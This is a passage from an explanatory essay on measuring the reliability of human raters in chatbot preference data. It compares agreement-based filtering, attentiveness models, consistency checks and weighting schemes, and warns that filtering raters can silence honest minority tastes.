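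The bigger obstacle for chat assistants is that users rarely judge the same answer. A company could show many users the same answers, but it would lose the benefit of having people judge answers to questions they care about.

### Honest minorities

Methods based on agreement also assume that each item has one right label, so on matters of taste they can count an honest opinion as an error.

Suppose 100 people compare a short and a long explanation on many topics. They all read carefully and report their real preferences, but eighty always prefer the short explanation and twenty always prefer the long one. The Dawid–Skene method would label the short explanation "correct" each time and estimate that the twenty are almost always wrong. It would then count their votes for the long explanation as evidence for the short one.

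Other methods remove such people. In *am-ELO*, Liu and colleagues filter out voters whose choices fit the overall ranking too poorly. In the example, a company that did this would conclude that everyone prefers short explanations, when a fifth of people don't. Liu and colleagues also suggest rewarding voters by how well their choices fit the ranking, which would give voters a reason to guess what the majority likes instead of choosing what they like themselves.

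*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examines this danger in methods for removing spammers, people who label without trying. One method, MACE, estimates how likely each annotator is to give the true answer and which labels they tend to give when they are not trying. The paper ranks annotators by such scores and removes the lowest as spammers, varying how many it removes. Its main warning is that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. A rule that always removes the ten lowest-ranked annotators will do so even if nobody is spamming, and those ten may just have unusual opinions.

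Agreement is still a sensible test of raters on questions with a right answer. A company could therefore use factual questions to test raters' competence, without judging them on disagreements about tone and length. However, someone who is careless about facts may still know exactly what tone they like.

### Testing effort without a second opinion

The method of Cai and Li checks how often each user picks the stronger of two models, so it doesn't need anyone else to judge the same answers. In their formula, μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully:

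chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

If people prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user should choose it 62% of the time. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then how attentive each user is likely to be.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users, who made 30 to 50 choices each. When a simulated user was paying attention, a reward model chose the answer; otherwise the choice was random. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their choices. In all four main tests, this model's win rate against the untrained version was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everybody's choices.

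When the two answers came from equally strong models, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. In that case, careful and careless users both choose each model about half the time, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart.

These tests show that the mathematics works if users behave as the model assumes, but not that real users do. The simulated careless users chose at random, but a real one may always pick the longer answer. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, that person will look very attentive. The reward model that simulated an attentive user also judged the trained models, so the test had no independent measure of whether people would prefer the results.

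The method can also penalise minorities. A careful user whose tastes favour the weaker model's style looks the same as a careless one.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar model for paid annotators. In their model, an annotator judges a certain share of pairs carefully, called the annotator's commitment, and flips a coin for the rest. They ask how many labels a company would have to check to estimate that commitment.

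The usual check on an annotator is to have an expert judge the same pairs, but careful people often disagree about chatbot answers. If 60% of careful people prefer answer A, and the annotator and expert each choose as a random careful person would, they will agree 52% of the time. An annotator who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. On a pair where 95% prefer A, the careful annotator will agree about 90% of the time and the coin flipper still 50%, so the check is much better at telling them apart.

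Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest number of labels that any such check would need on four preference datasets. Three required roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These are best-case figures for a test that uses the true share of people who prefer each answer, which a real company wouldn't know. Liu and colleagues also point out that a company that can afford to have experts check hundreds of labels could have them do the labelling instead.

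Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. Someone who chooses at random will repeat their first choice half the time, while a careful person will usually repeat it whether or not others agree. In the example of the long and short explanations, all 100 people would pass. Liu and colleagues calculate that this check often needs fewer labels than the expert check, particularly when opinions are closely divided.

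A lazy annotator who always picks the longer answer would still pass the consistency check, and someone who remembers their first choice will look more consistent than they are. The check is also harder to use with ordinary users than with paid annotators because, as Cai and Li note, a company can't require users to judge the same answers again.

### Two ratings are too few

All of these methods need many ratings from each person. Hata and colleagues could predict crowdworkers' later accuracy from five early tasks, but someone who chooses between chatbot answers twice provides much less evidence.

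Suppose, as in one of Cai and Li's simulations, that 80% of users are attentive on 98% of their choices and the rest on only 20%. People in general prefer the stronger model 74% of the time. If a user makes two choices and picks the weaker model both times, the formula still gives a 58% probability that the user is in the attentive group. If the user picks the stronger model both times, that probability rises from the initial 80% to only 88%.

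Cai and Li propose that a company could accept a user's choices only when it is 95% sure that the user is attentive. Under these assumptions, a new user would have to pick the stronger model six times in a row to qualify, so no one with only two choices could. The rule would exclude every occasional rater, including the most careful.

Repeated questions have the same limitation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items and says that it takes at least 15 to 20 repeats to estimate one person's consistency reliably. At a rate of 5%, someone would have to give 300 to 400 ratings to produce that many repeats, which only a prolific rater would do.

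Twenty repeats would expose most people who choose at random, since a random chooser has only about a 2% chance of matching at least 15 earlier choices. But even 20 can't reliably separate a careful person from a slightly less careful one. Suppose a fully careful person repeats 95% of their choices, or 19 of 20 on average, and someone who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. The second person will still match at least 19 about a fifth of the time.

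However, a company can measure occasional raters as a group. If 10,000 people each make two choices between the stronger and weaker models and pick the stronger one 68% of the time, their average attentiveness is (0.68 − 0.50) ÷ (0.74 − 0.50), or 75%. That figure is enough for the company to decide how much weight to give the whole group, though not to identify the careless members.

It is hard to find out how often careful people prefer the stronger model. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts measure this on a few tens of examples. With 50 examples, their figure of 74% could easily be off by six points, and the estimate of the group's attentiveness could then fall anywhere from 60% to 100%. The experts' tastes may also differ from those of ordinary users.

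### Consistency comes in degrees

A company might still hope to separate its good prolific raters from its bad ones. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to do this with about 100 people who had rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same size drawn from that person's ratings. A result of 1 would mean the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across all the requests.

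Most people scored below 1, so their ratings followed some pattern. The scores were spread continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the differences in scores. The researchers didn't test whether people who rate more are more consistent.

The less consistent half were also more lenient, rating requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, so dropping them would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. When the researchers simulated verdicts by panels of five people, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues put the share of requests affected by filtering at 18.6%.

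The measure probably doesn't capture only inconsistency. One request about self-harm might come from a worried parent, while another asks for a method. Someone who rates them 10 and 95 will look less consistent than someone who rates both 95, but may have judged them better. Some of the "inconsistent" people may therefore have been making finer distinctions, which would also explain why they rated fewer requests as very harmful. If so, filtering them out would remove careful judgments along with careless ones.

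Even if the measure is sound, filtering can replace noise with bias. In the formula, it lowers σ² but may raise *b*². The company would see that the ratings had become less noisy, but not that they had moved away from what users think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

No natural cut-off separates good raters from bad ones, so it makes more sense to weight raters differently than to exclude anyone. If neither group is biased, the formula implies that each person's average should be weighted by 1 ÷ (τ² + σ²/*n*). With the numbers from the first example, someone who has given 200 ratings should get about four times the weight of someone who has given two, rather than the hundred times they get in a plain average of all ratings.
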